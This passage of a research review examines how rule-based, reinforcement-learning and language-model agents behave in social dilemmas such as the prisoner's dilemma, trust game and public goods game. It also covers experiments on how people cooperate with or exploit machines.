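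The 15.5% figure therefore describes only the 1% of societies that survived. It is good evidence that these societies needed parental care, but poor evidence that selection tends to produce it. The sharing was also directed at the agents' own offspring, which is quite different from generosity to strangers.

Memory had little effect, probably because agents had short lives, moved around and seldom met the same neighbour again. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' Reciprocator had a similar problem when each pair played only one or two games.

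The reputation results are more useful to a designer because they depend on how the reputation system works. When a single gift earned a permanently good reputation, agents shared a little more and stole slightly more than under the ordinary reputation system. An agent could make one gift and then steal for the rest of its life without losing its good reputation. The amount of sharing varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation larger than the average.

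When a single theft gave an agent a permanently bad name, stealing fell to 20%. Agents evolved rules for stealing from those with bad names, and these thefts gave them bad names too. Thieves then robbed one another, and many died before they were old enough to reproduce. They resembled the immoralists in Helbing and colleagues' simulation, who cheated and punished other cheats. A system that punishes thieves can therefore reduce theft without producing any agent that a designer would want to copy.

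Spronck and Berendsen conclude that ethical behaviour can evolve under the right circumstances. Their results support that, but they give at least as much support to the claim that it usually doesn't evolve in a simulated world like theirs.

### Thieves and donors with reputations

Hegde, Agarwal and Rao (2020) report a result more favourable to morality in *Ethics, Prosperity and Society*. Their "virtue agents" are also placed on a grid, but in this model cooperation creates wealth. In about 95% of turns, an agent and a neighbour each choose how far to cooperate, from 0 to 1. Full cooperation costs an agent 2 units and gives its partner 5. In the other 5% of turns, the agent must either donate 20 units to a neighbour or steal 20 from one, and 80% of the population hears about it.

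Each agent has a fixed level of ethics, $\varepsilon$, the probability that it donates when it has to choose. Donors favour poor neighbours with good reputations, and thieves favour rich neighbours with bad ones. Agents then cooperate more with partners who have a good reputation among their neighbours.

Unethical agents were richer at first and poorer later. How long their lead lasted depended on how strongly people's opinions changed after a donation or a theft.

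| Reputation gained by donating | Reputation lost by stealing | Round in which ethical agents took the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 0.008 | 165 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 88 |
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 54 |

After 1,500 rounds, wealth rose steeply with $\varepsilon$. Adding ten fairly ethical agents to 90 unethical ones also increased the whole society's wealth, and the increase was larger when the ten were more ethical. Donations and thefts only move wealth between agents, so the increase must have come from greater cooperation.

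Much of this follows from how much the designers made a good reputation worth. An agent that always steals gains 20 units about once in twenty turns, and one that always donates loses 20 as often, so the thief is ahead by an average of 2 units a turn. Each agent plays about 1.9 ordinary games per turn, counting those its neighbours start, and a fully trusted agent receives 5 units more per game than one that nobody trusts. Ignoring gifts received and losses to theft, the donor needs a reputation only about 0.21 higher than the thief's, on a scale from 0 to 1, to make up the difference. It soon gains this advantage because news reaches 80% of the population.

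Hegde and colleagues also varied whether society responded more strongly to donations or to thefts. If $\omega_d$ is the reputation gained by donating and $\omega_t$ the reputation lost by stealing, these acts change an agent's reputation on average by an amount proportional to

$$\varepsilon\,\omega_d - (1-\varepsilon)\,\omega_t$$

An agent's reputation rises on average only if $\varepsilon$ exceeds $\omega_t/(\omega_d+\omega_t)$. With a gain of 0.01 and a loss of 0.03, the agent must donate more than 75% of the time. An agent that improves from 10% to 50% still loses reputation, so it benefits little. If the gain is 0.03 and the loss 0.01, the threshold falls to 25%. These thresholds are approximate because ordinary games also affect opinions, but they explain the pattern that Hegde and colleagues found. Wealth rose steeply among unethical agents where society mainly rewarded, but only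 among agents that were already quite ethical where it mainly punished.

They suggest that rewards may therefore give unethical people a stronger reason to improve, but agents in the simulation could not change their level of ethics, so none could respond to this incentive. The broadcasts were also always accurate, whereas in Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' simulations, errors in what players saw eventually let selfish agents win.

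The unethical agents aren't self-interested maximizers either. They steal more often, but in ordinary games they cooperate with well-regarded partners by the same rule as the other agents. A self-interested agent would cooperate only as much as it needed to keep a good reputation, and might donate just often enough to maintain it. Hegde and colleagues did add tit-for-tat and a few other established strategies, but none of these plans ahead. Tit-for-tat ended with a high reputation, while a version that begins by defecting ended with a low one.

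### When each type did better

The four competitions used different types and scores, so they can't give a single ranking. As in Danielson's tournaments, the winner depended on which other rules were competing. But the conditions that favoured each side have something in common.

| | Selfish agents did better | Human-like or moral agents did better |
|---|---|---|
| Ruvinsky and Huhns | When others kept giving to them regardless of their conduct | They drew level with selfish agents when gifts depended on past generosity |
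| Bazzan and colleagues | In early rounds, and against altruists in their own group | In the long run, in a group without egoists |
| Spronck and Berendsen | In most designs, where theft paid better than food | When children needed care and stealing was impossible, in 1% of societies |
| Hegde and colleagues | Before reputations had separated | Once reputations affected cooperation |

Moral behaviour was advantageous when agents were generous mainly to those who had earned it and when the gains from cooperation at least matched what agents gave up to cooperate. An agent that gives to everyone may meet the second condition but not the first. This counts against the philanthropic agent and any agent that crudely copies average human giving, but not against people, who usually notice when someone keeps taking and never gives.

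Which agent is better also depends on whether it needs to outdo its neighbours. An egoist in the mixed group was richer than its altruistic neighbours but poorer than the altruists in the all-altruist group. A trading company competing with other firms might prefer the egoist, while a hospital choosing robots for a whole ward would care more about how the group does.

None of these competitions included an agent that pursued its own payoff with any foresight. Such an agent would give when a reputation was worth having, keep its money when nobody was watching, and cooperate with strangers who could retaliate. Simpson and Willer's egoists behaved much more like this than the selfish agent did, apart from the 22% they gave in private. Some of the best evidence about self-interested rationality in these simulations therefore comes from an agent modelled on people.

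## Learning agents and language models in social games

Most agents in those competitions follow rules their designers chose in advance. A learning agent develops its behaviour from the rewards it receives, so its designer chooses its goal but shapes its behaviour only indirectly. Language models complicate this further because they have learned from an enormous amount of human writing before they play a game.

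### Rewards for being moral

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns to prefer those that bring more reward. *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) used this method to train agents whose rewards represent different moral theories.

| Agent | Reward in each round |
|---|---|
| Selfish | Its own points |
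| Utilitarian | Both players' points added together |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting against a partner who cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 |
| Virtue (equality) | 1 minus the gap between the players' points divided by their sum |
| Virtue (kindness) | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 |
| Virtue (mixed) | The average of the equality reward and a kindness reward of 1 |

Two agents play each other 10,000 times. Each observes only the pair of moves from the previous round, $s$, and keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the reward that move $a$ will lead to in the long run. After receiving a reward $R$ and observing the new pair of moves $s'$, it updates the estimate:

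$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ (0.01) sets how far one round can shift the estimate, and $\gamma$ (0.9) sets how much weight later rewards get. The agents start by moving at random and rely increasingly on their estimates as the game goes on.

They play three games, including the volunteer's dilemma, also called Chicken, and the stag hunt. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or settle for a hare alone, so cooperating is best if the partner cooperates too.

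| | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 each | 4 for the defector, 1 for the cooperator | 2 each |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 4 each | 5 and 2 | 1 each |
| Stag hunt | 5 each | 4 and 1 | 2 each |

The utilitarian, deontological, kind and mixed agents learned to cooperate with one another in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the selfish agent learned to defect against everyone, so it exploited these four types in every run.

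Much of this follows from the rewards. In all three games, cooperating raises the joint total whatever the partner does, so the utilitarian agent always gains by cooperating. The kind agent's reward doesn't depend on its partner.

The deontological agent is more puzzling because it kept cooperating with a selfish partner in every run, although its reward gave it no reason to. The reward represents a norm of conditional cooperation, so once a partner has defected, the agent gets zero whether it cooperates or defects. Its continued cooperation probably comes from how the program chooses between two moves with equal estimates rather than from a moral principle.

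Only the equality agent defended itself in the prisoner's dilemma. It gets a reward of 1 whenever both players score the same, so mutual defection is as good as mutual cooperation. Against a steady defector, it gets 1 for defecting and 0.4 for cooperating. However, two equality agents ended in mutual defection in half of their runs. The equality agent also exploited the more cooperative types in 15% to 20% of runs, although Tennant and colleagues found that much longer training slowly made it fully cooperative. Mixing equality with kindness in equal parts removed the protection, because cooperating with a defector then earns 0.7 and defecting only 0.5.

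The selfish agent was less destructive in the other two games, but this seems to be due to chance rather than better judgement. In the stag hunt, it defected in up to 43% of runs, even though it would earn 5 by cooperating with a steady cooperator and only 4 by defecting. In the volunteer's dilemma, where defecting against a cooperator does earn more, it defected in 56% to 57% of runs. Both rates are fairly close to 50%. All partners move at random early in training, and against a random partner either move earns an average of 3 points in both games, so chance probably determined whether the agent learned to cooperate or defect. An agent that receives selfish rewards is therefore not always a good model of *homo economicus*.

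Like the philanthropic agent in Ruvinsky and Huhns's simulation, the cooperative agents treat others well but have no defence against a partner who doesn't reciprocate. Tennant and colleagues suggest letting agents choose their partners, or combining moral rewards with selfish ones. They leave open what would happen if a norm required agents to answer defection with defection.

### Language models and the people they learned from

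Language models learn from human text, so they might behave like people in these games. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tested this by giving OpenAI's GPT-4o the same games that 112 people had played in an earlier experiment. They also tested o3-mini, a small reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through intermediate steps before answering. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and o3-mini from early 2025, so the results are not a guide to current products.

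In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, the second player sees the first player's move before responding. The table gives averages over six sets of payoffs for each game.

| | People | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperates when moving first | 30% | 97% | 1% |
| Cooperates after the partner cooperated | 31% | 98% | 1% |
| Cooperates after the partner defected | 6% | 2% | 0% |
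| Trust game: invests | 44% | 97% | 0% |
| Trust game: returns money | 33% | 95% | 0% |
| Ultimatum game: offers an equal split | 51% | 96% | 2% |
| Ultimatum game: accepts | 91% | 92% | 100% |

In most rows, people fall between GPT-4o, which is far more cooperative than they are, and o3-mini, which plays almost exactly like *homo economicus*.

GPT-4o also responded less to incentives than people did. As mutual cooperation became more valuable, the share of people who cooperated when moving first rose from 18% to as much as 43%, while GPT-4o's rate stayed between 94% and 100%. GPT-4o expected only about half of other players to cooperate when moving first, whereas people expected others to cooperate about as often as they did themselves.

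Lu and colleagues summarized these differences by fitting a utility function to each set of choices:

$$u = (1-k)\,\pi + k\,\pi^{*} - \alpha\,b - \beta\,a$$

$\pi$ is the payoff a player expects, and $\pi^{*}$ is the payoff it would expect if the other player used the same strategy, as in the formula for *homo moralis*. $\alpha$ measures how much the player dislikes falling behind by $b$, which is something like envy, and $\beta$ measures how much it dislikes getting ahead by $a$, which is something like guilt. People had a $\beta$ of 0.24 and an $\alpha$ of 0.16, while GPT-4o had a $\beta$ of 0.61 and an $\alpha$ of almost zero. The degree of morality $k$ was low for both, at 0.10 for people and 0.05 for GPT-4o.

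A guilt of 0.61 is extreme. Giving away one point lowers a player's score by one and its lead by two, so a player with guilt much above 0.5 will give points away until both players have the same number. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) reports this behaviour in a dictator game, where GPT-4o gave half of its 100 points in 99% of trials, while people give 28.3% on average.

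The wording of the instructions also mattered a great deal. When a player had just defected, GPT-4o cooperated 2% of the time under the instructions that Lu and colleagues had rewritten for a machine, which is the figure in the table, and 95% of the time under the exact instructions given to people. Lu and colleagues describe its behaviour as qualitatively similar under both sets of instructions. That is true of most rows in the table, but the rise from 2% to 95% turns a conditional cooperator into an unconditional one, which any selfish partner could exploit.

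These results cast doubt on the assumption that training on human data yields human morality. The two models come from the same company and presumably learned from much the same kind of text, yet one cooperated nearly always and the other almost never, so the text alone can't explain the difference. Developers also train models further after they learn from text, for instance by rewarding answers that people rate highly, and Li and Shirado suggest that chatbots acquire their generosity from this later training. It may also have caused the amplified moral biases that Cheung and colleagues found.

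A designer who accepts the imitation view can't assume that an off-the-shelf chatbot bargains as people do. GPT-4o's excessive generosity, for example, would get its owner worse deals.

### Tuning a model towards a theory

Lu and colleagues wanted agents that would follow a stated utility function. They first tried telling GPT-4o what to value. When they told it to be purely self-interested, it still cooperated almost every time its partner had already cooperated, although a self-interested player who moves second gains nothing by doing so.

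They then fine-tuned two copies of GPT-4o on examples of correct play, one for *homo economicus* and one for *homo moralis*. They used only 400 examples for each copy, all from the sequential prisoner's dilemma. Each example contained the payoffs, a worked calculation and the best strategy for that type of agent. The calculations assumed that other players behave like the people in the earlier experiment, of whom 28% cooperated in response to cooperation and 11% in response to defection.

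In one example, mutual cooperation is worth 81 points each and mutual defection 38. A lone defector gets 90 and the cooperator 34. A self-interested player moving second defects, because 90 is more than 81 and 38 is more than 34. For a player moving first, the expected payoffs are

$$\text{cooperate: } 0.28 \times 81 + 0.72 \times 34 = 47.16$$

$$\text{defect: } 0.11 \times 90 + 0.89 \times 38 = 43.72$$

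The self-interested player therefore cooperates when moving first and defects when moving second. Most of the examples were likewise chosen to distinguish the target type from others, such as an altruist, who would play differently.

The moral copy learned from the utility function of *homo moralis* with $k = 1/2$, five times the estimate for people, so it was not meant to imitate them. Its behaviour in one test game suggests that it learned more than a rule to cooperate. In that game, players get 45 points each if both cooperate, but if one exploits the other they get 90 and 10, an average of 50. Each player is equally likely to move first, so a player who doesn't yet know its role would do slightly better if everyone followed a rule under which one player exploits the other. The moral copy returned cooperation in only 32% of sessions in this game, compared with 100% in the other five games.

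| | Tuned towards *homo economicus* | Tuned towards *homo moralis* |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperates when moving first | 100% | 98% |
| Cooperates after the partner cooperated | 0% | 89% |
| Cooperates after the partner defected | 0% | 6% |
| Trust game: invests | 100% | 99% |
| Trust game: returns money | 55% | 88% |
| Ultimatum game: offers an equal split | 100% | 100% |
| Ultimatum game: accepts | 56% | 49% |

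The tuning clearly separated the two copies when they moved second in the prisoner's dilemma, but it was less successful elsewhere. A self-interested player never returns money in a one-off trust game, but the copy tuned towards self-interest did so more than half the time. It also refused every offer of 15 points in the ultimatum game, where refusing left it with 10. Even in the game it had trained on, its first move was often inconsistent with its own predictions. With payoffs of 90, 45, 15 and 10, it predicted that about half of its partners would cooperate whatever it did. Cooperating was therefore worth about 28 points and defecting about 50, yet it cooperated every time. Lu and colleagues suspect that their training examples included too many cases in which cooperating first was the right answer. The untuned o3-mini behaved much more like *homo economicus* than the model they had tuned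 to do so.

The moral copy also departed from its theory. According to Lu and colleagues, a Kantian agent of this kind would propose an unequal split in the ultimatum game and accept any offer, but the moral copy always proposed an equal split and refused about half of the offers it received.

Lu and colleagues next tested both copies outside the games. In one set of questions, each copy had to imagine riding in a self-driving car with a family member or a co-worker. The copy tuned towards self-interest rated its willingness to buy a car that saves the most lives, even if that means sacrificing its passengers, at 20 out of 100 with a family member aboard and 87.5 with a co-worker. The moral copy gave about 66 in both cases. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the self-interested copy responds to personal stakes. But with the family member aboard, its willingness to buy a car that always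 protects its passengers was 0, even though a self-interested passenger should want that car most. People rated it at 46.

### A moral agent that prices too low

In the most informative test, pairs of identical agents ran competing shops for 300 rounds. Both shops would charge 1.47 if each maximized its own profit in a single round, while a monopolist who owned both would charge 1.93. One version of the instructions stressed long-run profit, and the other pointed out that undercutting a rival brings in more customers.

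| Average price | Long-run profit | Undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Tuned towards *homo economicus* | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Tuned towards *homo moralis* | 1.64 | 1.44 |

The moral copies charged the least under both sets of instructions. Customers would welcome that, and Lu and colleagues consider the price of 1.44 consistent with Kantian preferences. But the utility function behind the training examples recommends higher prices than self-interest does. Suppose both shops charge $p$, and let $s$ be the share of potential customers that each of them serves. With the demand in this study, neither *homo moralis* shop wants to change its price in a single round when

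$$4(p-1)\big(1-(1+k)s\big) = 1$$

The price is 1.47 (the competitive price) when $k = 0$, about 1.71 when $k = 1/2$, and 1.93 (the monopoly price) when $k = 1$. As in the earlier price-fixing example, the formula includes what the shops earn but leaves out their customers.

The tuned model therefore behaved more attractively than its theory recommends, and the theory can't explain why. Perhaps the model connected the word "moral" in its training with low prices, as human writing often does. Each pair had only three runs per set of instructions, so the averages may also be partly luck. Either way, 400 examples from one game changed the model's behaviour in other games without making it follow the utility function there, so a designer who wants an agent to follow a particular principle in a shop has to test it in that setting.

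### Moral types by instruction

In *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution* (2026; an earlier version was titled *Why Are We Moral?*, 2025), Zhou, Tang and colleagues assigned moral types to agents using only instructions, then let them compete for survival. The agents are hunter-gatherers in a text-based world, where they collect plants, hunt, share food, talk, rob, fight and have children. Hunting brings in more food than gathering but is dangerous, though hunting together is safer.

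Every agent has the goal of surviving and reproducing, and its instructions add one of four types.

- Self-focused agents care only about themselves. They have children but don't look after them.
- Kin-focused agents care for their relatives and treat everyone else as a means.
- Reciprocal agents care for those who show similar concern for others.
- Universal agents help anyone and harm nobody, even when others exploit them.

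GPT-5-mini chose every agent's actions. Instructions alone had failed to make GPT-4o consistently self-interested in Lu and colleagues' games, but Zhou and colleagues also had each agent keep a memory of every other agent, make plans, and check before acting that its plan suited its type. Another model could then identify an agent's type from its behaviour 89% of the time, compared with 67% without the memory, planning and checks.

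Each run began with two agents of each type, and children inherited their parents' type. A type counted as surviving if any of its members were alive at step 80, so several types could survive in the same run.

| Condition | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Self-focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: plentiful food, visible types | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
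| Less time to talk before acting | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In the baseline, kin-focused agents accepted help from universal agents and spent the surplus on their own children. Once a family was large enough, it no longer needed outsiders. When food was scarce, reciprocal agents hunted together and kept free riders out. When agents had less time to talk, kin-focused agents often didn't get the firm commitments they wanted before a hunt, so they didn't join. When agents' types were hidden, reciprocal agents sometimes mistook cooperators for selfish agents. Universal agents didn't make these judgements, an advantage that Zhou and colleagues call an escape from the cost of moral judgement.

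The explanations are plausible, but there are too few runs to confirm most of them. Under scarcity, the results for reciprocal and universal agents differ by one run. Universal agents survived in all four runs with hidden types and in half of the baseline runs, but a difference at least that large in their favour would arise by chance about 14% of the time. The collapse of kin-focused agents is better supported. They survived in six of eight baseline runs, but in none of the four runs with scarce food and none of the four with less talk. Each difference from the baseline would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

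Zhou and colleagues conclude that selection strongly disfavours selfishness in every setting, but in the baseline, self-focused agents survived as often as reciprocal ones. Elsewhere, self-focused agents did worse partly because of how they were defined. Newborns start with very little health and usually need food from a parent, which self-focused parents never provide. A *homo economicus* that valued having descendants would feed its children. Zhou and colleagues also report that self-focused agents attacked one another as rivals. This is a more interesting reason for their failure because the instructions did not require it.

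The project page for Zhou, Tang and colleagues' *Investigating Moral Evolution via LLM-based Agent Simulation* (2026) differs from the published paper on which agents won. According to the page, universal agents win when communication is limited, but the paper's counts show that reciprocal agents survived in more of those runs. The page also says that reciprocal agents die out when types are hidden, but they survived in two of the four runs. The paper's counts are the better guide, and the disagreement shows how easy it is to draw conclusions that four runs don't support.

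One model could play all four types recognisably, which matters more than the survival counts for understanding what models learn from human text. Human writing is full of saints, thieves and devoted parents. A model trained on it can apparently produce any of them on request, so a designer still has to decide which one to ask for.

### Reasoning and generosity

Li and Shirado found that GPT-4o cooperated less when prompted to reason before answering. They tested it in a four-player public goods game in which each player either keeps or contributes 100 points and the pool doubles. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly. Its contribution rate fell by about 60% when it had to write out five or six steps of reasoning first, and with 15 steps it contributed in only 33% of trials. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again reduced the rate by 57.7%.

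They then compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same four companies, again in games played once.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperates | Public goods: contributes | Dictator game: share given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% | 50% → 42% |
| Google, Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% | 47% → 30% |
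| DeepSeek, V3 → R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% | 49% → 28% |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% | 41% → 32% |

Cooperation fell in every pair, but by very different amounts. The drop was small for Claude, where the same model was tested with reasoning off and on. GPT-4o and o1 may differ in other ways that affect cooperation, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap between them. The experiment with written steps avoids this problem because it used GPT-4o throughout. DeepSeek's V3 hardly cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without reasoning, which is further evidence that training on human text doesn't guarantee cooperative behaviour.

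Reasoning had less consistent effects on punishment. In one game, a player could pay to penalize someone who had taken points from a third party. GPT-4o did so in 98% of trials, and the reasoning model o1 did so in 59%. DeepSeek's reasoning model punished slightly more often than V3 in the same game.

In groups that played ten rounds together, those that cooperated less gained far fewer points. Four copies of GPT-4o together gained an average of 3,932 points, close to the 4,000 they would have gained by always contributing. Four copies of o1 gained 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on their contributions, and GPT-4o then contributed less and less. Similarly, Bazzan and colleagues' egoists were richer than the altruists in their own group, but the group as a whole fell behind.

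Li and Shirado compare this with the disputed theory that people are generous on impulse and become selfish when they calculate. They speculate that reasoning methods inherited something from poker programs, since poker is a game in which one player can win only what others lose.

A simpler explanation is that a model needs a goal before it can calculate what to do, and the instructions didn't provide one. They stated how many points each player would get but not whose points mattered. In one trial, GPT-4o broke the problem into five steps and included "ensure self-interest" in the last one. It then followed the arithmetic correctly, since a player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 back. An impartial agent using the same arithmetic would contribute, because the contribution turns 100 points into 200 in total. Better reasoning would make each of these agents more reliable by its own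 standard, but it wouldn't determine which standard to use.

Reasoning also lowered the share given in the dictator game to around 30% for three of the four reasoning models, close to the human average. This is an improvement if the aim is to match human behaviour, but a decline if the aim is to make agents generous.

Tests on newer models suggest that reasoning doesn't always make language models selfish. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) covers three reasoning models, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2. Their average cooperation was 91.2 with generous partners and 17.7 with partners who tried to extort points from them. They also cooperated more when partners had a good reputation (61.9 against 41.5). The partner's displayed emotion made no overall difference. The models' behaviour is much closer to the conditional cooperation of people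 in public goods experiments than to o3-mini's complete refusal to cooperate.

A larger comparison of 25 models, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), includes a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 71.5% of its moves, Gemini 3 Pro in 56.8%, and GPT-5 Nano, a small model, in 1.5%. Claude sometimes cooperated even after its partner defected. Gemini typically cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth, when its partner could no longer retaliate. A calculating player would do the same if it expected its partner to reward cooperation, but none of the programmed egoists in the earlier simulations planned that far ahead.

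The company that made a model was a good predictor of how much the model cooperated. All of these companies train on human writing, and several sell models that reason at length, so neither human training data nor lengthy reasoning determines how an agent will treat its partners. Depending on the developer's later training and the deployer's instructions, an agent's behaviour can range from near-constant defection, as with GPT-5 Nano, to continued cooperation with someone who has just cheated it.

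## How people treat cooperative and selfish machines

A generous agent does well only if its partners reciprocate, and for most social agents those partners will be people. Ruvinsky and Huhns took the numbers for their 2008 simulation from people dealing with one another, which amounts to assuming that people would treat a machine the same way. Defenders of imitation often also expect people to share and reciprocate with an agent that does so like a person. Many experiments have tested this assumption, and it is only partly true.

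### Equal trust, less generosity

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) covers 162 studies that compared how people respond to a machine and to a person in the same role. It included only studies in which the machine and the person performed equally well. In one study, participants gave an impromptu speech and then heard the same scripted feedback from either a robot or a human.

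The pooled analysis used 146 of the studies. Some of its results are below, in standard deviations. A negative number means people showed less of the response towards machines.

| Response | Difference | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour, such as sharing in a dictator game | −0.65 | 9 |
| Moral engagement, such as feeling guilty | −0.38 | 8 |
| Holding the partner responsible | −0.51 | 12 |
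| Strategic choices in economic games | −0.09 | 13 |
| Trust shown in behaviour | −0.02 | 18 |
| Taking advice from the partner or adapting to it | 0.00 | 22 |

The first three differences are statistically significant and the last three are not. If generosity follows a bell curve, a gap of 0.65 means that a randomly chosen person dealing with a human would be more generous than one dealing with a machine about 68% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. For moral engagement, the figure is about 60%.

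People rely on a competent machine about as much as on a competent person, but they care less about treating it well. The average difference in economic games is small, but it combines different games, so people may still treat human and machine partners differently in some of them.

The evidence also covers only older machines, because Zhou and colleagues searched for studies in February 2024 and found none on generative AI that met their criteria. Most of the experiments involved a single short encounter, and most participants were Western or East Asian. The result on prosocial behaviour comes from only nine studies, although these agree fairly well. Zhou and colleagues suspect that people may come to find language models more likeable and socially present without becoming more generous to them, because the lack of generosity may reflect what people think a machine is. That is a reasonable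 guess, but settling it would require experiments with language models.

### Taking advantage of a cooperative machine

People might cooperate less with machines because they expect machines to be selfish, or because they see a chance to exploit machines they expect to cooperate. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments designed to separate these explanations.

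In their version of the trust game, the first player can stop at once, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player, who then chooses either to give both players 70 points or to take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Each point was worth two cents. Some participants played against another person and others against an AI agent, and they knew which. The researchers described the AI as developed to reason similarly to humans, and it cooperated as often as people had in the same role.

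Other participants played the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken or the stag hunt. The table shows how many cooperated, and how many expected their partner to.

| | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
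| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

None of the differences in expectations was statistically significant, so distrust can't explain much. The largest gap in behaviour came from second players in the trust game, who already knew that their partner had trusted them. Three quarters of them rewarded a person for this, but only a third rewarded a machine.

The stag hunt tests whether people like beating machines. In that game, a player who defects against a cooperator finishes ahead of the partner but earns 50 points instead of the 100 from cooperating. Few people did this to the AI, and the gap between 86% and 80% could easily be chance. People seem to take advantage of machines for the money rather than to beat them.

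A first player who trusts someone may only be hoping to earn more points, so Karpus and colleagues also designed a game in which the second player can take a risk to benefit the first but cannot earn more by doing so. The first player then either splits two dollars equally or keeps both. After this kindness, 43% of participants split the money with a person and 22% with an AI. Those who kept everything felt much less guilty when the other player was a machine.

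In one replication of the trust game, participants learned that the AI was earning money for the institution it represented, and they still exploited it. This makes it harder to argue that they had no reason to feel guilty because a program can't enjoy money. An impartial agent would also ignore the program's points if they benefited nobody, but here they benefited the institution. Karpus and colleagues acknowledge that an institution is not a particular person whom the loss would hurt, so people might behave better towards an agent that was visibly bargaining for such a person.

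### Japan and the United States

The participants in those experiments came from an American online labour market. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan. Among second players in the trust game, 66% cooperated with a person and 56% with an AI. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rates were 41% and 42%. People in Japan who exploited a cooperative AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans.

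The trust game provides good evidence that the tendency to exploit machines is weaker in Japan than in the United States, but Karpus and colleagues' conclusion that it is absent in Japan is a little too strong. The ten-point gap among participants in Japan was not statistically significant, but there were too few participants to rule out a moderate tendency. The reason for the difference between the countries is less clear. A common explanation is that objects can have souls in some Japanese traditions, but Karpus and colleagues cite a survey of 50 studies which found that people in Japan view robots less positively than people in several Western countries do.

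How people treat a machine depends on who they are, just as responders' behaviour does in the ultimatum game. An engineer who wants to predict how a machine will be treated has to consider which people will interact with it.

### Machines as teammates

People can also benefit from a machine's generosity without cheating it. In the collective-risk dilemma, each member of a group decides whether to give up some money to prevent a disaster. If too few contribute, everyone may lose whatever they have left.

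In 2022, Elias Fernández Domingos and colleagues published an experiment with this game in which some groups of six contained three people and three artificial agents whose strategies had prevented the disaster in earlier groups. *The art of compensation* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2024) reports that the mixed groups succeeded no more often than groups of six people, but the people in them kept more money on average, which suggests that they left more of the paying to the machines. Groups made up entirely of artificial agents playing on people's behalf did better than human groups.

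Terrucha and colleagues then built an evolutionary model of such teams, in which simulated players imitate those who earn more while the artificial agents never change. The payoffs explain most of what happens. Let $c$ be the share of a player's money that contributing costs, $r$ the probability of losing everything if the group fails, and $P$ the probability that this player's contribution makes the difference between failure and success. Contributing pays if

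$$rP > c$$

If a contribution costs 10% of a player's money and the risk is 90%, the player should contribute when there is more than an 11% chance that the contribution will be decisive. If the artificial agents are certain to contribute enough by themselves, that chance is zero and the player keeps the money. If the agents are unreliable, the chance may be much higher.

In the model, when the risk was high, cooperative agents made the other players contribute far less, while uncooperative agents made them contribute more. When the risk was low, cooperative agents greatly improved the group's success, and the other players contributed about as much as before.

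An impartial agent wouldn't always condemn holding back in this game, because contributions beyond the required number are wasted. It would hold back too once enough others had contributed. The objection is to how the contributions are divided, and that matters only if somebody owns the machines that keep contributing.

Other experiments are more encouraging. Terrucha and colleagues cite a review of 23 studies that used robots or virtual agents to promote helpful behaviour. About half reported positive effects, and the rest had mixed or inconclusive results.

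### Expectation, approval and trust

How people treat machines is separate from how they want machines to behave. Bertram Malle thinks people will trust robots with their vulnerable relatives only if the robots are morally competent, and he has tested whether people hold robots to human norms. In *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* (2015), he, Matthias Scheutz and colleagues described a runaway mine train carrying four miners. A repairman, or in another version an advanced repair robot, could divert the train onto a side track, where it would kill one miner instead.

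Participants more strongly expected the robot than the man to sacrifice the one miner, and they blamed the robot more than the man for letting the four die. So a robot that copied what people find acceptable in a repairman would fall short of what people want from a robot, which is a problem for the imitation view. The language models that Cheung and colleagues tested favoured inaction more than people do, so they would tend to make the choice for which people blame robots most.

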